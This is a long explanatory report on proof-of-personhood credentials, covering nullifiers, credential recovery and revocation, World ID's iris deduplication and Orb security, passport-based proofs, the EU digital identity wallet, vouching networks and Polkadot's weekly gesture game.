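A week later, Lena tries to join the gardening forum again with a new email address. Neither her secret nor the forum's name has changed, so her phone computes the same code, a41c. The forum finds a41c in its records and refuses her. If she altered her software to send a different code, the proof would fail. The forum can enforce a ban in the same way, without learning her name.

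If the two forums compare records, they see two codes with no visible connection. The issuer cannot link the codes either, because computing them requires *s*. If the issuer had chosen *s*, it could compute Lena's nullifier for every website and look up what she had posted. A nine-digit ID number would also be an unsafe secret, because anyone could hash all one billion possibilities.

A service can also set a higher limit. Adler and colleagues suggest that a website might allow each person three accounts with no visible link between them. The phone could add a number from 1 to 3 to the input of the hash, which would give three possible nullifiers.

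The credential doesn't stop other kinds of tracking. Two forums might still recognize Lena by her browser or network address. If she enrolls at noon and joins a forum a minute later, the timing may also reveal who she is.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a design that makes even repeat visits to the same site unlinkable. The issuer gives each person a limited number of single-use tokens, which it signs without seeing them. A site that receives a token learns only that a trusted issuer signed it. This gives more privacy than a nullifier, but the site can't recognize a banned visitor who returns with another token. Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept and a framework "without a deployment", although Adler and colleagues note that British Columbia was already issuing something similar in 2024.

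### Lost phones and stolen secrets

If Lena drops her phone in a river and has no copy of *s*, nobody can use her credential again. If the issuer refuses to replace it, she may lose access to every service that requires a credential. But if the issuer adds a new commitment and leaves the old one in place, anyone can get two credentials by pretending to have lost one.

The issuer could delete the old commitment, but only if it knows which one was Lena's. For the best privacy, it would record that her ID number had been used but not which commitment she registered. Keeping a record that links the two makes replacement possible, but the record is sensitive, and someone might steal or demand it. It would not reveal what Lena had done with her credential, because finding that out requires *s*. Adler and colleagues think the benefit may outweigh the loss of privacy if the issuer cannot track use.

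Even if the issuer deletes the old commitment, replacing a credential weakens the limit. Lena's new secret produces new nullifiers, so the gardening forum cannot tell that she already has an account and lets her open a second one. A banned user could return the same way by reporting a lost phone. Adler and colleagues recognize that easy replacement makes stolen credentials less valuable to thieves, but that if it is too easy, the issuer can no longer enforce one credential per person.

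A backup of *s* solves this problem, because the restored secret produces the same nullifiers. But a thief who finds the backup can pose as Lena. The thief can also compute a41c and 09e7, and anyone with both *s* and the forums' records can connect all her accounts, including ones she opened years ago.

Another approach is to derive the nullifier from something the person cannot lose. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) starts with an identifier that the issuer has certified. Several computers jointly turn it into a nullifier, using a key that none of them holds in full. The same identifier always gives the same nullifier, whatever happens to the phone. The scheme protects people from outsiders, and from the computers' operators unless enough of them collude, but not from an issuer that submits its own identifiers to see which nullifiers come out. The prototype took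 about 65 seconds to build a proof on a desktop computer. *LinkDID* (2023) also tries to combine recovery with a limit on duplicates, and aims to keep uses of a credential unlinkable even if the service and the issuer collude.

After a theft, the issuer has to revoke the credential so that services stop accepting it. If each service asked the issuer whether Lena's credential was still valid, the issuer would learn where she was using it. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) sets the goal of letting services check a credential's status without compromising the holder's anonymity. The list design can achieve this by having holders prove that their commitment is on today's list. However, the issuer must still know which commitment to delete, and any accounts the thief has already opened stay open until the service asks for a new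 proof.

Whoever can revoke a credential can also exclude people. In Porcelli's design, if a government cancels someone's digital identity, that person cannot get new tokens, though their old ones work until they expire.

Short expiry periods reduce the need for both recovery and revocation. If every credential expires after 30 days, the issuer can tell people who lose theirs to wait until it expires. That way, nobody has two valid credentials, the issuer doesn't need to know which one Lena lost, and a thief has at most 30 days to use it. But everyone has to renew about 12 times a year, which is hardest on people who struggle with enrollment. If each renewal comes with a new secret, bans also last at most 30 days. If people keep their old secrets, the issuer must check that each one still belongs to the person renewing it, which requires either a stored record or another proof.

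### What happens with several issuers?

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. If a service accepts credentials from *m* issuers, and issuer *i* gives each person *kᵢ* credentials, one person can open up to *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *kₘ* accounts. For example, a person with one credential from each of three issuers can open three accounts. The service cannot detect the duplicates from the nullifiers, because Lena can use a different secret with each issuer.

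Adler and colleagues still prefer several issuers to one. A single issuer would have great power over who can take part online, and people who distrusted it or lost their credential would have no alternative. As a compromise, Adler and colleagues propose "bounded credentials", which let each person have a few credentials but not many, because three fake accounts do much less harm than a hundred.

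The compromise works better for limiting spam than for counting votes. Suppose 10,000 people take part in a poll that accepts credentials from three issuers, and 500 of them vote three times while everyone else votes once. Those 500 are 5 percent of the voters but cast 1,500 of the 11,000 votes, or nearly 14 percent. People who qualify for only one issuer's credential could vote only once.

A service can reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different populations, such as two states that enroll only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same ID card could also check with one another whether someone had already used it. But some people may have chosen one issuer to avoid another, and a shared check would take that choice away.

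The formula also assumes that every issuer is honest. An issuer that sells credentials to anybody removes the limit at every service that accepts them. Properly issued and fraudulent credentials look identical in use, so a service may notice the problem only from the accounts' activity. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which could compare the number of credentials with the number of people the issuer has checked.

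### Credentials that people give each other

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal and adds a second type of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which show that the holder is unique and may also confirm basic attributes such as age. People issue each other "verifiable relationship credentials", which record reputation and real-world interactions.

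The framework defines security using "ideal functionalities", a standard method in cryptography. Researchers first describe an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the whole job. Here, that party would know who everyone was, refuse duplicates and tell each service only what it needed to know. Researchers then try to prove that a real protocol, with no such party, gives an attacker no more power than the imaginary arrangement would. Choudhuri and colleagues define ideal versions of resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability, and give efficient constructions that achieve them. This is stronger than an informal argument that a system seems private, but proofs about the cryptography can't show that an issuer's staff checked the people they enrolled.

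Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration of the same two kinds of credential. Two software contributors, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and issue each other relationship credentials confirming that they both work on open-source projects. When Alice later asks for contributor access to a project, she presents her personhood credential and the relationship credential Bob issued.

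A relationship credential would be weak evidence by itself, because a cheat could invent a hundred friends and have them all vouch. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* explains one defense, in which the holder proves in zero knowledge that the person who vouched is also a verified member of the community. A cheat would then need a real person's credential for each friend who vouches. Bob's credential adds evidence about Alice's record, which matters because a unique person may still be a poor choice to trust with a project's code.

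### Can AI pass as a person offline?

Adler and colleagues base their proposal on two things they say AI cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world, and break strong cryptography. The first limit keeps AI from enrolling. Tobin South, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that applicants will have to show up in person or have a relationship with the government, such as a tax ID number.

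The issuer doesn't always have to meet the applicant. A passport can be enough, because its holder had to complete some steps in person to get it. The protection then depends on how the issuer checks the passport. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that a phone can read, and AI cannot generate a valid signature by imitating one. A photograph of a passport and a selfie are much weaker evidence, since AI can forge both. Enrolling people by video relies on another behavioral test, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI can also imitate the head movements that some video checks ask for.

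Better voices and faces on a screen do not let software walk into an office, so the assumption still holds for in-person enrollment. But an AI agent could pay a person to go, or use a credential that someone had rented out. An attacker who broke into the issuer's computers could also add commitments to the list without anyone appearing in person.

### Can AI break the cryptography?

In 2024, Adler and colleagues noted that neither people nor AI systems had an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. AI has since found new attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely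 used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Its advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cited recent discoveries by AI companies. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

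OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the attacks break the affected standards or only weaken them. The public therefore cannot tell whether the attacks affect any personhood credential, but designers can no longer assume that AI is unable to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

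An attacker who could forge the issuer's signature or the zero-knowledge proof could create any number of fake people, though the issuer could stop this by switching to a different scheme. Recovering holders' secrets would also let an attacker link accounts that people had opened long before, and switching schemes later would not undo that. In Schnorr's method, someone who could work out the secret from the published number could both create fake people and link old accounts.

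### Which schemes have post-quantum versions?

The anonymous credentials that companies and governments are adopting are vulnerable to quantum computers, according to Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025). *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) reports that real-world systems have favored BBS signatures, which companies have implemented and standards bodies are working on. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) says cryptographers recommended them for the European Union's digital identity wallet. BBS signatures rely on elliptic curves, and the tokens in Porcelli's design rely on RSA. A large enough quantum computer would break both.

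Post-quantum alternatives exist, but they use different mathematics. *Post-Quantum Privacy Pass via Post-Quantum Anonymous Credentials* (Policharla, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2023) combines a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof with zkDilithium, a modified version of a signature scheme that NIST later standardized. Researchers had expected such combinations to be impractically large and slow, but this one was competitive with the best post-quantum blind signatures, which do a simpler job. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Privacy Pass* is a partial demonstration that runs in a web browser.

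*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme closer to a full personhood credential. A member can authenticate anonymously to a service up to *k* times, so setting *k* to 1 would allow one registration per service. It is the first post-quantum scheme of its kind that also lets the issuer add and revoke members. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) cites several other designs.

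These designs are less mature than the post-quantum standards for ordinary encryption and signatures. Cloudflare notes that post-quantum algorithms are more demanding to run and often cannot directly replace older ones. The assurance in the joint statement covers only NIST's standards, so it does not extend to schemes built from similar parts, such as zkDilithium, which is a modified version of a standard.

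A post-quantum scheme is not necessarily safe from AI either. Most of these designs rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has separately published work on lattices that reports theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM, a NIST standard. Johnson reports that the mathematics may be weaker than expected, but not by enough to stop using the algorithms. Anthropic says this work is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, saw an advantage in the timing, because any new problems that survive AI attacks while the world is still adopting them will deserve more confidence.

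Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than faith in any one algorithm. Replacing one is harder for personhood credentials than for most software. A website can change its encryption without involving its visitors, but an issuer that changes its credential scheme needs a new commitment from every holder. Holders could avoid another in-person check by using the old scheme to prove that they belong on the new list. They would have to do this before anyone could forge the old proofs, because after that the issuer could not tell real members from fake ones and would have to enroll everyone again.

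## Can an iris scan ensure one credential per person?

An iris scan can come close to ensuring one credential per person if the scanner is genuine and the enrollment system acts correctly on each result. Irises vary so much that software can find a repeat enrollment among millions of people, and World ID, the largest system of this kind, depends on this ability. Someone seeking a second credential is more likely to succeed by attacking the scanner, or the steps between a correct comparison and the issuing of the credential.

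To get a World ID at the highest level, a person looks into an Orb, an iris scanner about the size of a football. People can also get a World ID with a selfie or a government document, and each service chooses which level to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. A service that accepts selfies therefore doesn't require an iris scan.

### From an eye to a credential

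Tools for Humanity is the company that develops World ID. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025) and CCC's *Hacking the Orb*, a talk hosted by a German hackers' association, describe most of the process:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes. It also runs a liveness check, using several cameras and sensors to judge whether a living person is there and not a picture or a mask.
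2. Software turns the eye photographs into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros.
3. The system splits the code into random-looking shares and sends them to separate parties. Together they compare it with the codes of everyone already enrolled, without rebuilding any of them.
4. If nothing matches, the parties keep the shares for later comparisons, and the system adds the person's commitment to a list. From then on the credential works much like Lena's, with a different nullifier at each service.

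*Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) describes the usual way to make an iris code. Software finds the colored ring around the pupil, stretches it into a rectangle and applies filters that respond to its texture. It converts the responses into bits and creates a second string, called a mask, that marks unreliable bits, such as those from an area covered by an eyelid. To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of usable bits that differ. This share is about half for different eyes, as it would be for two series of coin tosses, and far lower for two photographs of the same eye. The system therefore declares a match when the share falls below a chosen threshold.

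Servers can calculate with numbers they cannot see. Suppose one server holds 52, chosen at random, and another holds −45. Neither server can work out the secret, 7, from its own number, but the two numbers add up to it. The servers also hold 90 and −86, which add up to a second secret, 4. Each server adds its own two numbers, and the results, 142 and −131, add up to 11, the sum of the two secrets. Neither server has seen either secret. Comparing iris codes also requires multiplication, for which the servers have to exchange further messages. According to Karakosta and colleagues, World's protocol keeps the amount of this traffic the same however long the code is.

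A single server could instead compare encrypted codes without decrypting them, so nobody would have to trust several parties not to pool their shares. But in the system Karakosta and colleagues built, each comparison took about 120,000 times as much computation as one between unencrypted codes. They also cite an estimate that 100,000 encrypted codes could take up 3.5 terabytes. At that rate, 18 million would need 630 terabytes.

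Splitting takes much less computation, but it requires more trust. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) notes that World's published protocol assumes an honest majority and "semi-honest" parties, meaning they follow the instructions even if they try to learn from the data. If enough of them colluded, they could rebuild people's iris codes. A party that broke the rules might also be able to change the result of a comparison.

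### Who runs World ID?

Sam Altman and Alex Blania founded Tools for Humanity in 2019, and the company set out to verify one billion people. By April 2026 about 17.9 million had signed up for its World ID, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, Axios reports. *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) still put the figure at "nearly 18 million" in June.

Tools for Humanity raised $115 million from investors in 2023. It had more than 500 employees before it began layoffs in June 2026, and its chief information security officer had recently left, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). In July the World Foundation, the nonprofit behind the protocol, raised another $52 million by selling the project's cryptocurrency. Pantera Capital led the sale, and Bain Capital Crypto, Eightco Holdings, Selini Capital and Susquehanna Crypto took part, according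 to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026). The buyers cannot sell their tokens for 12 months.

Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, adopted the technology in October, according to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). Bain Capital's decision is weak evidence of outside confidence, since its cryptocurrency arm had invested in the project three months earlier.

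Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Tools for Humanity. Birchall argues that companies which "created the disease are now selling the cure", and points out that the market for the Orb grows each time OpenAI releases a more convincing image generator. Regulators in several countries have also banned World or taken action against it (Biometric Update, *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*).

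The company replies that users don't have to trust Altman. Its chief business officer, Trevor Traina, told Birchall that identity systems should not belong exclusively to governments or large technology companies, and that World ID must become a decentralized protocol "that belongs to everyone". Its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, said that nobody has to give Altman a photo and that "everything is open source and auditable". Birchall, however, describes only "much" of the infrastructure as open to inspection. Outsiders can check open code for design mistakes, but they can't tell from it which software a particular Orb is running or whether the parties holding the shares are keeping them apart.

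### One newcomer against everyone enrolled

Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint takes one comparison, but deduplication compares a newcomer's code with those of all *N* people already enrolled. Each comparison is another chance for an honest newcomer to match a stranger. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that two different people's codes match. If errors are independent, an honest newcomer matches no one with probability (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the system wrongly rejects them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

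The table uses two values of the false match rate *f*. One in ten billion is only an illustration. One in 200 billion comes from *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* by Daugman, who invented the standard method of iris recognition. He compared 632,500 images from border crossings in the United Arab Emirates with one another and found a false match rate below one in 200 billion.

| People enrolled | Newcomers wrongly rejected, *f* = 1 in 10 billion | Newcomers wrongly rejected, *f* = 1 in 200 billion |
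|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 55% | 3.9% |

At a false match rate of one in ten billion, a system would have wrongly turned away about 16,000 people by the time it had enrolled 18 million. They would have little evidence to support an appeal, since someone trying to enroll twice would also claim to be new.

The first false match comes much sooner than the table suggests. Among 23 people, a shared birthday is more likely than not, because they form 253 pairs. *Iris entropy capacity* applies the same reasoning to biometrics. If *f* is one in ten billion, a group of about 118,000 people is more likely than not to contain a matching pair, although a newcomer to that group would have only about a one in 85,000 chance of matching someone in it.

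World's published results do not show what *f* is for its own system. Its *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* indicates that its open-source software did at least as well as the commercial programs in a 2005 contest, and better than other open-source programs. But the contest used about 3,000 images, which form fewer than five million pairs, too few to measure an error rate of one in ten billion. Daugman's test compared 200 billion pairs, but it used other cameras and software, and the comparisons were not independent because each image appeared in hundreds of thousands of pairs.

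The formula's independence assumption also holds only approximately. When Wang and colleagues tested deduplication on photographs of faces, the formula predicted that 98 percent of newcomers would falsely match someone among the 1,645 people enrolled, but the measured figure was 83 percent. Even that lower rate would have made a face system with that software and threshold useless for a small town, which shows why World does not rely on faces for uniqueness.

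An operator can reduce false matches by requiring two iris codes to be more alike before they count as a match, but the system will then miss more people who enroll twice. Requiring both eyes to match involves the same tradeoff. If each eye has a false match rate of one in 100,000 and the errors are independent, the combined rate is one in ten billion, but someone trying to enroll twice then has to disguise only one eye.

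Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* warns that alcohol, which dilates the pupil, may cause false rejections, and that eye disorders may reduce accuracy. If a scanner at a locked door fails to recognize someone, it keeps an honest person out, but the same failure during deduplication gives an enrolled person a second credential.

### Correct comparisons, duplicate credentials

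Even perfect matching would not guarantee one credential per person. Wang and colleagues describe a man who opens two enrollment sessions at once. Each session compares his scan with the stored codes of everyone enrolled and correctly finds no match, because he is not enrolled yet. If the system then completes both sessions, he has two credentials.

A cheat could also exploit a system that takes one encrypted code for comparison and another for storage. The person submits a real code to be compared and a blank one to be stored. The comparison correctly finds no match, but the gallery stores only the blank one, so the same person can return and enroll again. In a third case, a server discards a new entry but reports that it has saved it.

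BioBind, the protocol that Wang and colleagues propose, closes these gaps by binding the steps together. A trusted enrollment station derives the code for comparison, the code for storage and the credential's commitment from a single capture, and signs a statement that they belong together. Several committee members must confirm any change to the gallery that cannot be verified from the public record alone. If anyone else has joined since the comparison, the system cancels the session and the person must start again.

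The last rule stops the man with two sessions, but it also interrupts honest people who enroll at the same moment. Such overlaps could be constant with thousands of scanners in use, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how many simultaneous enrollments their design could handle. They tested the attacks on their own prototype and on a simplified model of another research system. They did not audit the current World ID system, and could not tell from the published sources they examined whether it has equivalent safeguards.

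The researchers also tested whether people could enroll twice by changing their appearance. They enrolled a neutral photograph of each of 98 people, then tried to enroll the same people again with pictures showing different expressions, glasses, a partly covered face or a turned head. Of 3,273 attempts, 1.8 percent got through. Covering the eyes or hair worked about 6 percent of the time. A threshold that allowed fewer false matches let 4.6 percent of all attempts through.

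The experiment used photographs of faces, not irises, so the 1.8 percent is not an error rate for World ID. A smile changes the shape of a face but hardly alters the texture of an iris. Someone trying to disguise an iris would more likely use a patterned contact lens, which the experiment did not test.

Any biometric system needs to limit attempts. If each try has an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, a person has about an even chance of getting a second credential within 38 tries. The system cannot easily count one person's attempts, because it cannot identify the person until it finds a match. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on staff at the enrollment station to notice someone who keeps coming back.

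### Fake eyes and compromised Orbs

A cheat who wants many credentials needs many different irises, and could try showing a genuine Orb something artificial. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Buterin (2023) worried about 3D-printed fake people. The liveness check is the main technical defense against them. Even if a fake works, collecting many credentials is slow, because each one requires a new eye pattern and another session at the Orb, perhaps with staff watching.

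Taking over an Orb would be far more productive for an attacker, and iris comparison would not stop it. The attacker could invent iris codes and have the Orb submit them as if they came from photographs of real people. An invented code would differ from every stored one on about half of its bits, just as a new person's would, so the parties comparing the codes would honestly and correctly report that it was new.

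Each Orb has a cryptographic key that identifies its requests, and a registry lists the keys that the system accepts. World's whitepaper, in the copy published by WorldDAO, calls it a "primary concern" that somebody might register a fraudulent key and send requests that seem to come from a real Orb. It argues that proper standards for setting up the devices should make this "very difficult". It also calls for in-person audits of the places where Orbs operate, to catch dishonest operators as well as tampered machines.

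The CCC talk concedes more bluntly that "everything can always be hacked". Attackers have a financial motive to hack an Orb because fake sign-ups can later earn them cryptocurrency. The Orb's defenses include starting only software with a valid signature and restricting which files can be changed or run.

In August 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) published a six-week review of the Orb's software that found 12 issues. The Orb's maker fixed the only one rated high severity, which was in the component that reads QR codes. Another, involving internal communication channels that any program on the device could use, remained unresolved. The review is more than three years old, and it looked for software flaws, so it does not show how often a fake eye would pass.

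An auditor would probably notice an Orb that suddenly enrolled 5,000 people a day, so a careful attacker would keep to a believable pace. At one enrollment every two minutes for ten hours a day, a single compromised Orb could create 300 fake people a day, or about 110,000 a year. To expose the fraud, an auditor would have to count the Orb's visitors. World could then cancel every credential that came from that Orb, but the real people who had enrolled there would lose theirs too.

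Governments could afford such an attack. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that hostile states might compromise Orbs and use false World IDs to run armies of bots that pass as people. The manufacturer is also a risk. As Buterin argued, outsiders cannot verify that an Orb contains no hidden way to create identities, so even with decentralized software, everyone would still depend on whoever builds the hardware.

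Adding Orbs makes enrollment easier but also gives attackers more machines to target. In April 2026, Sada told Axios that World would add enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles that most residents would be within about five to ten minutes of one. Some of the financial firms that adopted World ID in October will keep Orbs in their own offices, Nusca reports. Each of these Orbs can verify new people for every service that accepts World ID, so each service depends on the security of machines in other companies' offices.

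## Can identity documents, vouching or meetings prove personhood?

Identity documents, vouching and meetings can all provide good evidence that an account belongs to a real person, but they are less reliable at stopping that person from enrolling twice. Meetings are best at preventing this because nobody can be in two places at once, but few people attend them. Documents are more practical because most adults already have one, although relying on them lets governments decide who can enroll.

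### From a passport to an anonymous proof

The signed data on a passport's chip includes the holder's name, birth date, nationality, photograph and passport number. A phone can check the signature and build a zero-knowledge proof that some country signed the data, without revealing any of it. The applicant doesn't have to visit an office or an Orb.

It is harder to give each passport holder a private nullifier for each service. A passport number, like the ID number discussed earlier, would be an unsafe secret because the issuing country and any hotel that has copied the passport know it. Either could use it to recognize the holder in a forum's records. A random secret would prevent this, but a cheat could pick a new one for every account.

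A safer design uses the passport only at enrollment. The phone sends the issuer a code derived from the passport, and the issuer checks that nobody has used it before. The issuer then adds to its list a commitment to a new random secret, and the holder uses that secret from then on, as Lena did. The government might learn that a citizen had enrolled, but not which accounts she opened.

The designer must still choose which data to derive the code from. A renewed passport has a new number, so a code derived from the number would let someone enroll with both the old passport and the new one. Name and birth date stay the same after renewal, but some people share both. Among 1,000 people with the same name, and birth dates spread evenly over 80 years, about 17 pairs would share a birth date, and the system would wrongly turn away one person from each pair. Anyone who changed their name could also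 enroll again.

A second passport from another country causes a similar problem, because both passports are genuine and neither country has to know that the other issued one. A dual citizen with two accounts does little harm on a discussion forum, but can vote twice in an online poll.

A forger who prints a convincing passport still cannot produce the country's digital signature. The greater danger is a genuine passport in a false name. Ford argues that a determined fraudster may need only one official who is gullible, corrupt or open to blackmail, and can build the false identity around a name from a gravestone. Fraudsters can also exploit the process for replacing lost documents, because governments must issue replacements to people who have little left to prove who they are. A person with one documented life history can also have a second, as spies do.

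A government could also cheat deliberately. Its passport office could sign data for 100,000 people who don't exist, and the zero-knowledge proofs would make the fake people indistinguishable from real ones. A service could require users to reveal which country signed their passport and refuse those from a country it suspected, but that would also shut out the country's real citizens.

### Why a selfie is weak evidence

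A valid signature shows that passport data is genuine, but not that the person using it is the passport's holder. Anyone who has read the chip may have kept a copy of the data. Some passport chips, but not all, can prove they are the original by answering a fresh challenge. Companies that enroll people remotely therefore often ask for a selfie video as well. Software compares the face with the passport photograph and runs a liveness check, for example by asking the applicant to turn their head.

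The main weakness of a selfie check is that the applicant controls the phone, whereas the Orb's maker chooses its cameras and sensors and can try to detect tampering. A cheat can replace the phone camera's output with generated video that animates the passport photograph and turns the face as soon as the instruction appears. Software that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen will find neither, because neither was in front of the camera.

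A phone's hardware can confirm that nobody has altered the app or the camera. This makes the attack harder, but it means trusting the phone's manufacturer and turning away people with older or modified phones. Even a perfect selfie check would only match an applicant to one passport, so it would not reveal that the same person had already enrolled with another.

### The EU wallet in December 2026

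The EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for storing credentials such as an identity card or driver's license, is a much larger attempt to put state documents into digital form. EU law requires every member state to offer at least one wallet, but people don't have to use one, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

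Most EU countries are going to miss the December 24, 2026 deadline for providing a digital identity wallet. In September only three of the 27 had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On December 2 Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be ready, as Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports. He also said that the European Commission was still working out the certification requirements. This may explain the difference, since a country can release an app before anyone can certify it. Germany plans to release its app, "d-you", in January 2027, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). Germans have used their electronic identity card less than politicians hoped, so the wallet may not become popular even once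 it is available.

According to slides by the cryptographer Lehmann, the law bars issuers and others from obtaining data that allows a user's transactions to be "tracked, linked or correlated" unless the user explicitly agrees. The law also requires the wallet to support techniques that ensure "unlinkability", which was misprinted as "unlikeability" until the EU corrected it in April 2025.

The wallet's proofs do not yet fully meet that standard. A credential with an ordinary digital signature shows the same signature every time, which cryptographers at HPI, a German computer science institute, describe as a unique identifier. Two services that receive it can tell that they have the same visitor. Issuers can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use copies, each with its own key and signature, so that the services have nothing to compare. But the issuer made every copy, and can still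 identify the holder if it pools its records with a service. Batches are also a burden for issuers and wallets, since somebody who uses a credential ten times a day would need 3,650 copies of it a year.

As with Porcelli's single-use tokens, a forum cannot recognize a returning visitor. To limit each person to one account, it would have to ask for something that stays the same, such as an identity number, and the user would lose the privacy that the copies provided.

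Anonymous credentials could solve both problems, and the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has argued for them. Phones are one obstacle. Their secure chips can hold a key that nobody can copy and use it to make ordinary signatures, but they cannot produce the proofs that schemes such as BBS require, according to Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European digital identity framework*. The holder could therefore copy the credential to a friend's phone. Another option is to hide ordinary signatures inside a zero-knowledge proof. The internet security nonprofit ISRG is developing zero-knowledge proofs that its partners plan to add to wwWallet, a European wallet.

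British Columbia's Person Credential, which Adler and colleagues cited in 2024, already uses anonymous credentials. The provincial government issues it to residents who have verified their identity, and they keep it in a phone app. They can choose which details to reveal, and each use produces a fresh proof, so services cannot link visits by comparing signatures. But the credential's format has no built-in nullifier, so a website that wants one account per resident still has to ask for identifying details. The credential is also available only to the province's residents, who number fewer than six million.

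State wallets also give governments influence over what information services may request. Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026), in *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement to the German parliament for the digital rights group epicenter.works, explain that every business must register before it can request data from a wallet. Governments must verify the business's identity, but each can decide whether to check that the business needs the data. Austria already checks this for its own identity system. Without such a check, a forum that only needs to know its users are people could demand their names.

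### Can people vouch for one another?

In a web of trust, members vouch for one another without a government. They sign digital certificates for one another, and each signature serves as evidence that the other member is a real person. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviewed systems built on this and similar ideas. Nearly all of them paid or planned to pay members a basic income in cryptocurrency to make honest membership worth keeping, but the income also gives cheats a reason to enroll twice.

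Counting the signatures that vouch for an account is not enough, because fake accounts can vouch for one another. Cheats have more trouble getting real people to vouch for their fake accounts, so graph analysis looks for groups of accounts with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network.

Suppose 10,000 real people have 50,000 connections among themselves, 1,000 fake accounts have 5,000, and only ten connections join the two groups. Software repeatedly starts from an account that the operators know is real and follows 14 connections, choosing each at random. If the real people are well connected to one another, only about 0.14 percent of these walks will end at a fake account, although fake accounts make up 9 percent of all accounts. A walk is about 70 times as likely to end at the average real account as at the average fake one, so the system can reject accounts where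 walks rarely end.

The method stops working if the cheat can deceive enough real people. With 1,000 connections between the groups, or one for each fake account, about 8 percent of walks end at a fake, and the average fake scores about 80 percent as high as a real person. The method can also reject real people. A village of 1,000 people with only ten outside connections would score as low as the fake accounts did in the first case.

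BrightID, a network whose members connect by scanning codes on one another's phones, looks for suspicious clusters of identities. It cannot easily catch a man who joins a chess club as Mark and a choir as Mike. Both groups have met a real person and can honestly vouch for him, so neither identity belongs to a suspicious cluster. Ford argues that vouching in general has this weakness, because people can gradually collect false identities by dealing with separate groups. He adds that checks strong enough to prevent this would invade people's privacy and exclude those without the right connections.

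Proof of Humanity combines vouching with public scrutiny. Applicants post a video of themselves and a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Anyone can challenge an application as fake or duplicate, and jurors decide the dispute. Making the videos public lets anyone check whether a face appears twice, but it also reduces applicants' privacy. AI-generated video weakens this check because an invented face won't match anyone already enrolled. BrightID and Proof of Humanity have both remained small compared with World ID, which has 18 million users.

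### A weekly game of copying gestures

Developers are testing a system called Humanity for Polkadot, a blockchain network, that replaces acquaintances with randomly chosen strangers. Thiolliere (2026), in *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works*, describes a game that everyone plays online at the same time each week:

1. A newcomer registers with a phone that passes a check on its software, or pays a deposit.
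2. The system assigns players at random to groups of six for two rounds, with different people in each round.
3. Each player in turn invents a gesture for the other five to copy.
4. Players approve or reject one another. Votes count for more or less depending on whether the system already recognizes the voter as a person.
5. A player who gets more weighted approval than rejection has attended that week, and gains points.

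Each consecutive week of attendance earns one more point than the last. Someone who attends three games, misses one and attends two more finishes with 8 points, compared with 21 for attending all six. The system recognizes a player as a person once they reach a threshold. If that were 100 points, a player who never missed a game would reach it in 14 weeks.

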